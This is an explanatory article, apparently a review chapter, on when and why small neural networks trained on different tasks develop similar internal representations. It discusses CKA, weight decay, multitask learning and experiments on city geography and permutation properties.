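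The winning entries to the 2026 Re-Align contest on representational alignment used this effect. In one track, contestants chose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would be as dissimilar as possible. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes an entry that lowered the average CKA to about 0.45 using only images of dogs and their wild relatives. The restriction to dogs does not account for the whole result, because the contestants also searched 6,250 candidate images for the set with the lowest similarity. The restriction also left some shared categories, since the candidates came from 118 dog breeds and seven kinds of wild canid, which are separate classes in ImageNet.

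The other track asked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA. According to Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the contestants expected vision transformers to win because they share an architecture. A set made up mostly of small convolutional networks scored much higher:

| Set of 20 models | First set of test images | Second set of test images | Contest images |
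|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Vision transformers | 0.49 | 0.39 | not submitted |
| Contest baseline | not reported | not reported | 0.56 |

*Dogs aren't Cars* attributes this to limited capacity. A small model may have room for little besides the categories, while a larger one can also develop representations of its own. If this is right, small networks could be especially likely to look alike. But the contestants did not train the same architecture at several sizes, so the models may be similar for other reasons. When Kornblith and colleagues varied only width, they found the opposite trend, with wider image classifiers having higher CKA scores.

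### Why modular addition forms a circle

Neural collapse theory assumes that the best arrangement keeps all classes equally far apart. In modular addition, the classes are related to each other, and networks can use a more compact arrangement. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97. Keeping all 97 classes equally far apart, as a simplex does, would have needed 96 dimensions, but the token embeddings and output vectors each formed a circle in two dimensions.

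The proposed explanation is a trade-off between the loss and the size of the weights. Weight decay continually shrinks the weights during training, which has a similar effect to adding a penalty for large ones. If the output matrix is the product of two trained matrices, weight decay on both amounts to a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which measure its strength in each direction. Using many directions therefore increases the penalty.

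| Arrangement of 97 unit vectors | Dimensions | Sum of singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 13.9 |
| Simplex | 96 | 96.5 |

In their example, the simplex's cross-entropy is only about 0.24 lower than the circle's. The circle's penalty is lower by 82.6 times the penalty coefficient, so the circle has the lower total loss once the coefficient exceeds 0.24/82.6, or about 0.003. This threshold falls roughly as 1/K as the number of classes K grows.

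This threshold is a poor prediction for any particular network. The calculation assumes a scale at which both arrangements give the correct answer a probability below 3%, whereas a trained network usually gives it a probability close to 1. It also compares only two arrangements, and others might do better than either. The observed circle is stronger evidence than the threshold is that modular addition departs from neural collapse.

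Unlike a simplex, a circle doesn't guarantee a high CKA score, even between two networks trained on the same task. A network can place the numbers around the circle in steps of 1, 2 or any other size up to 48. Two circles with the same step size have a CKA of 1, but those with different step sizes have a CKA of 0, because sine waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full cycle. If each network's step size were random, two networks would match in only 1 of 48 cases. Networks with matching circles may or may not use the same algorithm.

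### Easy features take up more variance

In earlier layers, and in networks with several outputs, the loss leaves much more freedom in how strongly to represent each feature. Lampinen and colleagues studied how networks use this freedom, using the four-layer network described earlier, which output the value of one input and the parity of four others (whether their sum was odd). Each feature determined one output, so both had the same role in the last layer. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that reviews the results, reports that the easy feature, the value of the single input, accounts for over 50% of the last hidden layer's variance and the parity feature for only about 5%.

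CKA squares these shares. If we ignore the remaining variance, two networks that share the easy feature but compute different parities would score 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.05²), or about 0.99. Two networks that share the parity feature but have different easy features would score about 0.01, even though they have more computation in common than the first pair.

The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned the feature, and grew fastest while the network was learning parity. Training the network on parity first narrowed the gap in variance, so learning order explains part of it.

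Another part of the gap arises because a network can compute parity in many ways. For two inputs X and Y, it can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can look separately for X without Y and Y without X. These methods use different intermediate features, which are missed if only the final parity is measured. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the parity feature's inputs. With this measure, the gap disappeared when the network learned parity first, and the harder feature sometimes explained slightly more variance. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together.

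Lampinen and colleagues also tested the effect of how common a feature is. They trained networks to output two single-input features and two parities, with one feature of each type present in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. The rarer features accounted for less variance, even though the networks' outputs were perfect for all four. The researchers suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features receive more updates.

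Some of this effect follows from how variance is calculated. If the distance between the groups with and without a feature stays the same, the feature's variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs that have it. That product is 0.25 for p = 50% and 0.09 for p = 10%, so the rare feature would have 36% as much variance as the common one even if the network separated both equally well. A researcher can remove this part of the effect by comparing the networks on inputs in which each feature is present half the time. Any remaining difference would come from training.

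Transformers had similar biases. Lampinen and colleagues trained encoder–decoder transformers, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, on 128 datasets of letter sequences. Each network had to classify eight groups of letters. The simplest task was detecting an exact match to a target, such as "A, B, C". Harder tasks were detecting a match in all but one letter, or reporting whether the number of matching letters was odd. They randomised the order of the outputs in each dataset.

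In the decoder's last hidden layer, simpler features and those that came earlier in the output generally accounted for more variance. Output order had little effect in the encoder. Two networks with the same output format could therefore look more similar in the decoder if their shared feature came first than if it came last. A researcher can test for this by randomising the output order independently for each network.

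In transformers trained on English sentences from an artificial grammar, a noun's identity accounted for more of the variance in the representations near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because each possible answer has its own output. Two tasks that share a feature with many possible answers may therefore score higher on similarity than two that share a yes-or-no feature.

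These biases are common but not universal. In transformers trained on nested brackets, the decoder most strongly represented the type of the first bracket, while the encoder most strongly represented the maximum nesting depth. Some image classifiers with residual connections favoured shape over colour, though colour was easier to learn. In the simpler four-layer networks, depth increased the gap between easy and hard features, while width had little effect. The optimiser mattered mainly in combination with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Fully trained networks that used both Adam and moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard feature, while those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent still favoured the easy one.

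### Two parity networks can look less alike than a parity and a linear network

To test how these biases affect comparisons, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report different pairs of features, with five random seeds per pair. They compared the networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two networks and correlates the two lists. Like CKA, RSA compares how inputs lie relative to one another.

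Two networks that each computed parities were less similar to each other than each was to a network that computed only single-input features. Measuring distances by angle gave a similar pattern. If similarity tracked what the networks computed, those trained on the same pair of features would be the most alike.

Lampinen and colleagues found in the follow-up that this could happen even when all the networks had the same task. Networks trained on the same several hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. A network trained on one easy and one hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. They attribute this to the many ways of computing hard features, which spread the variance over directions that differ between networks.

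A seed baseline may not be an upper limit on similarity across tasks. For a hard task, networks trained on the same task may score lower than networks trained on different tasks, even if they all started from different random weights. A score above the baseline may therefore mean that one of the tasks has an easier solution with a more consistent geometry, rather than that the networks shared starting weights.

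### How weight decay selects a geometry

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly which hidden geometries are possible in a two-layer linear network that has reached the lowest possible error. With W₁ and W₂ again standing for the weights of the first and second layers, they divide the solutions according to which quantities are as small as possible:

| Type of solution | What it minimises | Hidden geometry |
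|---|---|---|
| General | Only the error | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | The hidden states and W₂ | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight norm | W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the data |

Size here means the sum of squared entries. The geometry is fixed only up to rotations and reflections, which do not affect CKA.

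Random noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to the size of W₂W₁. The least-squares solutions minimise this error, but they allow almost any hidden geometry because many pairs of matrices have the same product. Noise in the weights adds an error that depends on the hidden states and W₂ separately. The networks most robust to this noise therefore have minimum-representation-norm solutions, whose geometry depends on the task.

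Weight decay favours the minimum-weight-norm solutions. Their geometry is also fixed, but it can depend more on how the inputs are encoded. Suppose the inputs in the eight-token example encode property 1 with amplitude 3 and properties 2 and 3 with amplitude 1. Network A must output properties 1 and 2, and network B properties 1 and 3, each with amplitude 1.

To report property 1, the two layers together must multiply it by 1/3. The weights are smallest if each layer multiplies it by 1/√3, which gives it a hidden amplitude of 3/√3 = √3. The other properties need no rescaling, so their hidden amplitude is 1. These are the amplitudes in the original example, so the two networks score 0.90. In the minimum-representation-norm solutions, both reported properties have the same hidden amplitude, and the score is 0.50.

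The tasks are the same in both cases. The difference of 0.40 comes from the strength of property 1 in the inputs, which weight decay partly preserves. The two types of solution are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is approximately true of balanced one-hot tokens.

Weight decay can also remove similarity. If network A had to output only property 2 and network B only property 3, the solutions with the smallest weights would not represent property 1 at all, however strong it was in the inputs, and the score would be 0. Without weight decay, property 1 could remain in both networks' hidden states even if their output layers didn't use it. A high score between networks trained with strong weight decay is therefore somewhat better evidence that both tasks use the shared directions.

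Training may stop before weight decay has had its full effect, and small networks are rarely linear. Braun and colleagues tested some of the same ideas in digit classifiers like the one described earlier, whose ReLU neurons output zero for negative inputs. They modified the trained networks without changing any output, for example by duplicating neurons or adding neurons with no outgoing connections. When they added noise to the weights, both kinds of modified network lost accuracy faster than the originals, although duplication was less harmful.

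Neurons with no outgoing connections could easily inflate CKA. If two networks both had many such neurons that responded to the same property, the networks would look similar whatever their tasks were. Weight decay would shrink these neurons' incoming weights, because those weights do nothing to reduce the loss.

Braun and colleagues also simulated random movement among equally good solutions in linear networks. For the flexible types, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks being compared computed the same function. For the two fixed types, minimum-weight-norm and minimum-representation-norm, the scores stayed constant, but a network of one type was not perfectly similar to a network of the other even when both computed the same function. Researchers should therefore use the same weight decay for every network in a comparison, including those used for the seed baseline.

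### Noise in stochastic gradient descent

The optimiser can select a geometry even without weight decay. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a few examples and takes finite steps. To a first approximation, this has the same effect as adding a small penalty for large gradients on individual examples, so among solutions with the same loss, SGD favours those where these gradients are smallest.

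Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show how strong this effect can be in a simplified setting, where a deep linear network sits between two fixed, invertible matrices that stand for the rest of a larger model. The training targets include random noise that is independent of the inputs. They prove that in all solutions with the smallest gradient penalty, every layer has the same geometry up to rotation and scale, so CKA between any two layers would be 1. This holds across any two networks trained on the same targets, even if they differ in depth and width and receive differently transformed versions of the inputs.

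Most solutions with the lowest loss do not produce this similarity, so it comes from the optimiser and not from the loss alone. With infinitely small gradient steps, the optimiser's penalty vanishes and the final geometry depends on the starting weights. Networks that stop at a poor solution, or whose inputs contain different additional features, would not match perfectly either.

This result depends on the targets, and Ziyin and Chuang show that applying different transformations to them changes the geometry. If two networks were trained to output unrelated properties, the same theory would not predict that they become similar. In the example with properties 2 and 3, their score would be 0. The result can explain why networks trained on the same task converge, but not why networks trained on different tasks would.

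The penalty may also matter little for noiseless synthetic tasks. Under the squared-error loss that the theory assumes, every solution that fits such a task perfectly has zero gradient on every example. The penalty is therefore zero for all of these solutions and cannot favour one over another. Modular addition with correct labels is such a task, although networks usually learn it with cross-entropy, where the gradients approach zero without reaching it.

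Ziyin and Chuang say that weight decay breaks the perfect similarity, and Braun and colleagues find that the smallest weights have a fixed geometry. These claims are compatible because the geometry is fixed only for given inputs. For a given dataset, minimum-weight-norm networks with the same number of layers all have the same geometry at each layer. If one network receives its inputs in a transformed form, as with the amplitude of property 1 above, that geometry changes, but the solution that SGD favours does not. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports that different networks, both linear and nonlinear, became significantly similar in experiments, but that weight decay did not lead to the same representations in all of them. Most comparisons of small networks use identical inputs, so in practice weight decay is more likely to make two networks trained on the same task look alike than to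 make them look different.

### What networks share after training on random labels

Researchers can use random labels to test what training does when there is no rule to learn. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) assigned labels to images at random, so a network could fit them only by memorising examples. They found that the first layer still learned something systematic about the images.

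"What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?" compares the principal components of the first-layer weights with those of the inputs. For normally distributed inputs, it proves that the two sets of directions match on average after training on random labels, regardless of the number of labels, the later layers or the learning rate. Only how strongly the weights represent each direction can vary. In experiments, this strength usually rose with the inputs' variance in that direction, then fell for the directions with the most variance. The match also appeared with real photographs, for both random and real labels.

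The proof follows from symmetry. If the inputs vary equally in two directions, and neither the labels nor the starting weights favour one of them, training cannot favour one on average either, so preferred directions can come only from the data.

Two wide networks trained on unrelated random labels should therefore have similar first layers, because training strengthens and weakens the same input directions in both. This similarity would be a training artifact, since the labels have no common rule. Maennel and colleagues did not measure CKA, so it is unclear how much training raises or lowers the similarity that untrained networks already have from receiving the same inputs.

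The learned directions affected later training. A network trained on 20,000 images with random labels often learned faster when the researchers retrained it on 25,000 new images, with either real or random labels. To check whether the matching directions caused this, they started new networks from random weights with the same variances and covariances as the trained weights. In a simple network, this recovered almost all of the benefit. They also constructed starting weights for three layers directly from the images, without training on random labels. After 100 training steps on real labels, these networks reached 40% test accuracy, compared with 31% for networks with ordinary starting weights.

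Later layers instead became more specialised to the random labels. In some settings, many of their neurons stopped responding after the switch to new images, which slowed learning. Artifacts of this kind are therefore most likely in early layers.

The theory gives less reason to expect high similarity scores in token embeddings. Balanced one-hot tokens are all equally far apart, so the inputs have no preferred directions for the weights to match. Uneven labels can still create preferred directions, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments with random labels. Two tasks could therefore produce similar embeddings if the same tokens had similarly uneven label distributions in both, even if each label was random.

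### Does using the same training objective matter?

Most studies of small networks use the same loss for every task, so they cannot show how much of the similarity comes from the loss. The best comparison across objectives uses much larger vision models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measured CKA between 64 models on 23 image datasets. Some models had learned to classify images, some to match images with text, and others to predict properties of images without any labels.

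The models grouped more clearly by training objective than by architecture or size. Those trained to match images with text were the most similar to each other, regardless of architecture. The study cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data because the two overlapped. For example, only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets.

The study also tested whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were relatively similar on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs was fairly stable, though the scores varied. The ranking was most stable for models trained without labels and least stable for classifiers. One possible reason, according to the study, is that classifiers fit their representations to the categories they learned, and these representations may not suit images from other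 categories.

On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity, so good performance did not require a common geometry. On datasets with a single type of object, such as flowers, accurate models were usually similar. This suggests that the task can limit the available solutions more in some domains than in others.

For small networks, a more direct test would be to train each task with both cross-entropy and squared error, then compare two tasks under all four combinations of losses. If similarity is high only when both tasks use the same loss, the loss probably causes much of it. If similarity is equally high when the losses differ, it more likely comes from the tasks, the data or the architecture.

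## When do different tasks lead small networks to the same structure?

Different tasks are most likely to lead small networks to the same structure when all the tasks depend on the same few hidden variables and each network learns more than one task. For example, networks that learned two or three kinds of geometry question about cities arranged the cities similarly, even when the networks shared no kind of question. When each network learns only one task, a mathematical relation between two tasks also makes the networks more alike, but the measured effect is small. Kornblith and colleagues reported an early example of similarity across training sets in 2019, when they compared image classifiers trained on the datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

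### Why more tasks leave fewer options

A representation with enough information for ten tasks also has enough for any three of them, but the reverse is not true. Adding tasks can therefore only shrink the set of suitable representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) calls this the multitask scaling hypothesis. The paper also argues that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation in the set, and that a bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice further.

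The argument is incomplete for networks with no task in common. Each network's tasks have their own set of suitable representations, and the two sets can shrink without coming closer together. They have to overlap only if the tasks depend on the same underlying variables. Huh and colleagues assume this because they treat images and text as two views of one world. Their evidence comes from large models, where calibration by Gröger and colleagues removed much of the trend in CKA. Small networks allow a cleaner test because the researcher chooses the underlying variables.

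A linear example shows how much the number of variables matters. Suppose each input has D hidden coordinates, uncorrelated and with equal variance, and each task is to report the input's position along one randomly chosen direction. Each network learns N of these tasks and solves them with the smallest possible weights. The geometry of its hidden states then depends only on the matrix

M = (c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ + … + c_N c_Nᵀ)^(1/2)

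where each c is a vector of length 1 along a task's direction. The CKA between networks A and B is

CKA = tr(M_A M_B) / √(tr(M_A²) · tr(M_B²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaged over random directions, networks with no task in common would score:

| Tasks per network | 2 hidden coordinates | 20 hidden coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.15 |

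With two hidden coordinates, two tasks are enough to cover both, so all networks trained on two tasks store the same information and differ only in emphasis. With 20 coordinates, two networks can each learn three tasks and still store mostly different information. Training on more tasks makes networks more alike in both cases, but the similarity score becomes high only when the tasks cover most of the hidden coordinates.

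### When correct answers reveal the hidden variables

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a related result for nonlinear networks. The network receives repeated noisy measurements of a hidden point with D coordinates, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. For each of several flat boundaries, it must output the probability that the point lies on the positive side. If there are at least D boundaries, their directions span the space and the noise is not zero, any network that outputs the correct probabilities must encode the best available estimate of all D coordinates. With common output functions, a linear probe can recover this estimate from the hidden state.

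The proof works because the distance from the estimate to a boundary can be calculated from the correct probability. If each measurement has noise of 0.2, the average of 16 measurements has a standard error of 0.2/√16 = 0.05. A correct probability of 84% then means that the estimate lies about one standard error, or 0.05, inside the boundary. On a plane, distances from two boundaries that are not parallel determine the point. Without noise, every correct probability would be 0 or 1, which would show only which side of the boundary the point is on.

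Vafidis and colleagues tested this in recurrent networks with 64 hidden neurons and a two-dimensional hidden point. They fitted a linear probe to three quarters of the plane, and it explained 96% of the variance in the remaining quarter. Networks trained without noise did not form this map of the plane. With more coordinates, the probes did badly if there were fewer tasks than coordinates. Transformers performed almost perfectly once the number of tasks matched the number of coordinates, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

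Vafidis and colleagues conclude that convergence between networks depends on how diverse and comprehensive their tasks are. The theorem covers only networks that solve all their tasks at once for each input, whereas most small transformers answer one question at a time. It also guarantees that a probe can find the coordinates, but not that the coordinates account for most of the variance, so two networks could both encode all the coordinates and still have only moderate CKA.

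### Contravariance theory

A single hard task may also narrow the range of possible solutions. Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024 that harder tasks have less varied solutions, which they called the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi turned this idea into theorems about two networks that solve the same task.

Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift, turns one network's representation into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from differences in scale.

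According to one theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, the useful neurons between those layers must match. A ReLU neuron's response has a kink where its input crosses zero. An affine map cannot remove or move a kink, so if the next layers are also aligned, both networks must have kinks in the same places. At least a fraction m/d of the neurons must match, where d is the width of the layer and m, the theory's measure of task difficulty, is the smallest number of neurons with which any network of this design could solve the task. If a task needs at least 60 of a layer's 100 neurons, for example, at least 60% must match.

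Another result extends the alignment backwards through the network. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, their neurons also match in the earlier layers, under these assumptions:

- Both networks are minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant neurons.
- The weights do not fall in a small exceptional set where different layers happen to produce the same output. This set has probability zero for randomly chosen weights, but training does not choose weights at random.
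- For approximate alignment, small differences in a late layer do not correspond to large differences in earlier ones.

Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still need to check whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional set. Many small networks are probably not minimal, because they often have far more neurons than a narrow synthetic task needs.

"Hard" also has a different meaning in the theory than in everyday use. The parity networks described earlier had a feature that was difficult to learn, but they looked unlike each other. This need not contradict the theory, because computing the parity of four inputs may take only a few neurons in a wide layer, which leaves many possible solutions. The theorems also concern affine maps, while CKA changes when networks stretch or duplicate the same features differently.

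The proof for two networks that solve the same task starts from their similar outputs and works backwards. The main difficulty with networks trained on different tasks is that their outputs can be unrelated, which leaves the proof without a starting point. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge this and say that the claim about different tasks in the same world still rests mostly on experiments.

### Seven questions about 5,075 cities

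Park built such a world from the map positions of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city had a random ID between 0 and 9999, so the ID revealed nothing about its location. The networks were six-layer transformers with a width of 128 that processed each question one character at a time. The questions and answers used for training contained no coordinates.

| Task | Question | Answer |
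|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Number |
| Triangle area | What area do three cities enclose? | Number |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Compass | In which direction is one city from another? | One of eight directions |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | True or false |
| Perimeter | What is the perimeter of a polygon of cities? | Number |
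| Crossing | Do two line segments between cities intersect? | True or false |

Park trained a separate network on each task, with three random seeds. A linear probe could read the cities' coordinates almost perfectly from the networks trained on every task except crossing, but the overall geometries looked different. The distance task produced thin threads of cities, the angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet, the compass task produced regional clusters, and the inside task produced a diffuse cloud. Each geometry formed within roughly the first 15% of training and then barely changed, although accuracy kept improving.

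CKA scores also varied, with some pairs of successful single-task networks scoring as low as 0.48 in layer 5. The distance task was the outlier, with low similarity to every other task. Networks trained on the same task could also differ substantially between seeds.

The variation may arise partly because each task leaves some properties of the map undetermined. A triangle's area stays the same if the map becomes twice as wide and half as tall, so a network that only computes areas need not preserve the map's proportions. If the original coordinates have equal variance, CKA between the original map and the stretched one is 0.75. A network that also learned angles would have to preserve the proportions, because stretching changes angles.

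This cannot be the whole explanation. The distances between all pairs of cities determine the map except for shifts, rotations and reflections, yet the networks trained on distance were the least like the rest. A task can require certain information without determining how much of a network's variance that information takes up.

### Networks with two or three tasks

When each network learned two tasks, the geometries became more regular and more alike. Park compared seven of these task pairs across three seeds in layer 5. Similarity was above 0.84 in every comparison between different task pairs, and at least 0.89 between networks trained on the same pair with different seeds. At this layer, changing the tasks made only slightly more difference than changing the seed.

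Some of these combinations shared a task, which could have raised their scores. Park therefore also trained networks on all 21 pairs and all 35 triples of tasks, then compared only those with no task in common. This left 105 comparisons between two-task networks and 70 between three-task networks. The average score stayed near 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 for both, but in layer 3 it continued to rise from two tasks to three.

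This pattern resembles the linear example with two hidden coordinates, where the score rises sharply from one task to two and more slowly after that. The match is only approximate because the example assumes that each task needs a single direction, whereas each of Park's tasks depends on both coordinates.

The shared geometry probably reflects the map itself. When Park trained one network on all seven tasks, the network's leading principal components showed a recognisable world map without a probe. The city IDs were random, so geography entered the training data only through the answers. Unlike the months of the year in natural text, the cities had no surrounding words that could reveal their position. Two networks that both store the map must therefore have learned it from their tasks.

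Park trained all networks on the same total number of examples, counting repeats. However, each task had its own million examples, so two-task networks saw twice as many different examples as single-task ones, each half as often. Training a single-task network on two million different examples would show whether this variety contributed to the convergence.

### What the failed crossing task shows

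When Park trained a network on the crossing task alone, its accuracy stayed near chance, probes could not recover the coordinates, and its CKA with the networks for other tasks was close to zero. This failure serves as an accidental control because the crossing network had the same architecture, city IDs, digit tokens and training loss as the others. If these were enough to produce high CKA, the crossing network should have resembled the successful ones.

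The control, a network that never learned the map, helps show how much similarity between the city IDs matters. In any untrained network, two cities may be close together if their IDs end in the same digit, and the control could easily have kept this arrangement. Its near-zero score suggests that the arrangement made up little of the variance in the successful networks, unless the control had lost it too.

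The failed network also differed from the successful ones in more than its knowledge of the map. A training artifact that appears only when the loss falls could be present in all the successful networks but not in this one. Most of the failed network's variance could also lie in a few unusual directions, which would hide any similarity in the others. The control is therefore good evidence that shared IDs and digits are not enough to produce the similarity, but weaker evidence that only geography contributed.

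Crossing did succeed when combined with any other task. Park suggests that the network learns where the cities are from the other task and can then learn to check for intersections. If so, the tasks share structure that the network uses, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

### Which baselines the city experiment includes

Park compared networks trained on the same tasks with different seeds, which provides a seed baseline. The paper does not report scores for untrained networks, shuffled rows or debiased CKA. Some of these gaps matter more than others:

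- **Chance inflation:** Each row combined the hidden states of a city's last digit and the punctuation mark after it, which gives 256 dimensions. With about 4,500 cities, the formula for unrelated tables gives a floor of 256/4,756, or about 0.05. Chance therefore explains little of a score of 0.85.
- **Position:** Park excluded IDs that begin with zero. The remaining IDs all have four digits, so every row within a network comes from the same positions, and centering removes the effect.
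- **Untrained networks:** Similar IDs could raise their score well above 0.05. The crossing result makes this explanation less likely for trained networks but does not replace the measurement.
- **Starting weights:** Park calculated the average for disjoint tasks separately for each seed, so the networks in each comparison may have started from the same weights. This cannot easily explain why the average rose with the second task, because the single-task comparisons used the same procedure.

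### Adding new cities

Park also tested whether the CKA scores predicted anything else about the tasks. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and called them Atlantis. He then trained the network that had already learned all seven tasks further, using questions about Atlantis from only one task. If the network stored all cities on one map, learning where Atlantis was should also have helped it with the other tasks.

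Training on angles helped with every other task, but training on distances helped with none. Across pairs of tasks, how much one task helped another correlated with the CKA between networks that had learned each task separately. This suggests that CKA reflected something about the tasks that still mattered after joint training. Some of the correlation may come from the distance task alone, because it had both low CKA and no transfer.

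The distance task also interfered with other tasks. Park expected training on two tasks to help as much as the better of the two, but combinations that included distance did worse. After such training, a probe trained on the original cities misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much as after training without distance. When Atlantis was in the data from the start, the network placed it correctly. So even when tasks share a map, later training may not update it for all of them. Park describes the link between CKA and transfer only as a correlation.

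### Related properties of permutations

Meng and colleagues tested whether a known relation between two tasks makes networks more alike. They trained 48 transformers on 16 properties of permutations, using three seeds for each property. The properties formed eight related pairs, such as descents and recoils. The average CKA was 0.1375 for related pairs and 0.0903 for the other 112 pairs.

To test this difference, the researchers shuffled the property names 100,000 times while keeping the scores fixed. Only 1.5% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large in the same direction, so the related pairs' higher similarity was probably not due to chance. Both averages were low, however. With 4,096 permutations and a width of 256, unrelated tables would score up to about 0.06.

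Some of the difference may arise because two tasks have almost the same answer for any given input. A peak is an entry larger than both neighbours, and a valley is an entry smaller than both. Peaks and valleys alternate, so their counts differ by at most one. Networks that encode these counts would look similar even if they computed them in different ways. This similarity counts as shared structure, though coarse, because it follows from the tasks.

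### Why transforming the inputs is a stronger test

Meng and colleagues then changed which inputs they compared, using two transformations. The inverse of a permutation exchanges positions and values, while the complement replaces each value k with n + 1 − k. For [1, 4, 2, 3], the inverse is [1, 3, 4, 2] and the complement is [4, 1, 3, 2].

The original list has one descent. Its inverse has one recoil, consistent with the identity, but its complement has two. The inverse is therefore the correct transformation for comparing a descents network with a recoils network, and the complement is a control. For peaks and valleys, the complement is correct and the inverse is the control. Across the eight pairs, the inverse is correct for two and the complement for six.

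As reported earlier, CKA was higher with the correct transformation than with unchanged or wrongly transformed inputs for all eight pairs. If the correct transformation were no better than a given control, each pair would be equally likely to have a higher CKA with either one. The probability that all eight differences would be in the same direction is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078.

This is stronger evidence than a high raw score because the networks are the same in all three conditions, so their width, loss, training data and starting weights cannot favour the correct transformation. Ordinary input similarity cannot explain the result either, because the complement preserves slot agreement just as the inverse does. The wrong transformation also rules out the idea that any change to the inputs would raise the score. The remaining explanation is that the networks respond to properties that correspond under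 the mathematical identity.

The test does not show that the networks compute those properties in the same way. After the correct transformation, both networks should give the same answer for every pair of inputs, except for one property pair whose answers differ by one. Meng and colleagues compared the last layer, which may already encode the answer, so any two networks that had learned their tasks could become more similar under the correct transformation, even if their earlier layers worked differently.

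The experiment also connects to contravariance theory, which starts from networks with matching outputs. A recoils network that receives inverted permutations meets this condition because it solves the same task as a descents network. Repeating the test at each layer would show how far back from the output the match extends.

### Four properties per network

In another experiment, each network learned four properties. The two networks in each comparison learned no property in common, but the researchers varied how many of one network's properties were related to a property the other learned.

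| Related pairs between the two networks | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2935 |
| 1 | 0.2752 |
| 2 | 0.2662 |
| 4 | 0.3648 |

Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison with four different sets of properties and three seeds, and the score rose at every step in only one of the 12 cases. Going from zero to four related pairs raised the score in seven cases and lowered it in five, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.77). The average increase was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

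Even without related pairs, these networks scored about three times as high as single-property networks whose properties were not directly related. The two experiments used different combinations of properties, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it matches the multitask argument's prediction. In the linear example with 20 hidden coordinates, increasing the number of tasks from one to four would raise the average from 0.05 to about 0.19.

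Meng and colleagues found further support by testing how well a linear probe could predict properties that a network had not learned. The average R², the share of variance explained, was 0.207 for networks trained on one property, 0.308 for eight and 0.301 for sixteen, compared with 0.215 for untrained networks. Training on one property therefore did not make the others easier to predict, but training on eight did.

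### Learning sums alone or with other operations

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) studied how a second task affects the structure of number embeddings. Its small transformers solved nested expressions containing operations such as maximum, median, addition and multiplication. Addition and multiplication were modular, so the answers wrapped around at a fixed number. Each number was a single token.

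The researchers looked for the smallest network that could learn each mixture of operations. Training on multiplication as well as addition reduced the required size by a factor of about 3.6 on average, but only when the modulus was not prime. Combining addition with an operation that alternately adds and subtracts gave no benefit, although those two operations look more alike than addition and multiplication do.

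The embeddings differed too. Networks trained on both addition and multiplication separated even numbers from odd ones, while those trained on addition alone showed only weak structure. However, Both and colleagues first averaged the tables of similarities between numbers over many successful networks, which can hide structure that varies between networks. As described earlier, a network can arrange numbers in a circle with different step sizes. For a modulus of 43, averaging over all 21 possible step sizes gives every pair of different numbers the same similarity, −1/42, so the average would show no structure even if every network had learned a perfect circle.

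Because a pattern survives averaging only if many networks share it, the result is better evidence about agreement between networks than about structure within each one. Joint training produced such a pattern, and training on addition alone produced a much weaker one. In one analysis, though, networks trained only on addition also approximately separated odd and even numbers.

Token frequency could partly explain why odd and even numbers separate for multiplication. With an even modulus, three quarters of the products of two random numbers are even. But odd and even numbers also separated when the researchers combined addition with maximum, minimum and median, where answer frequencies offer no comparable explanation.

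Two further experiments suggest that the networks used what they had learned from the other operations:

- In a transfer test, the researchers trained networks on addition and multiplication, then gradually removed multiplication. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on addition, compared with about 15% for networks of the same size trained only on addition. The structure in the embeddings persisted.
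- In a control, the researchers replaced the addition table with a random one in which the order of the two numbers still did not matter. Maximum and median now made the task harder instead of easier. Networks that learned the mixture failed to learn the random table, even though networks trained on that table alone could do so.

The random table had the same tokens and answer frequencies as ordinary addition, so the benefit of joint training depended on a relation between the operations, not just on more varied data.

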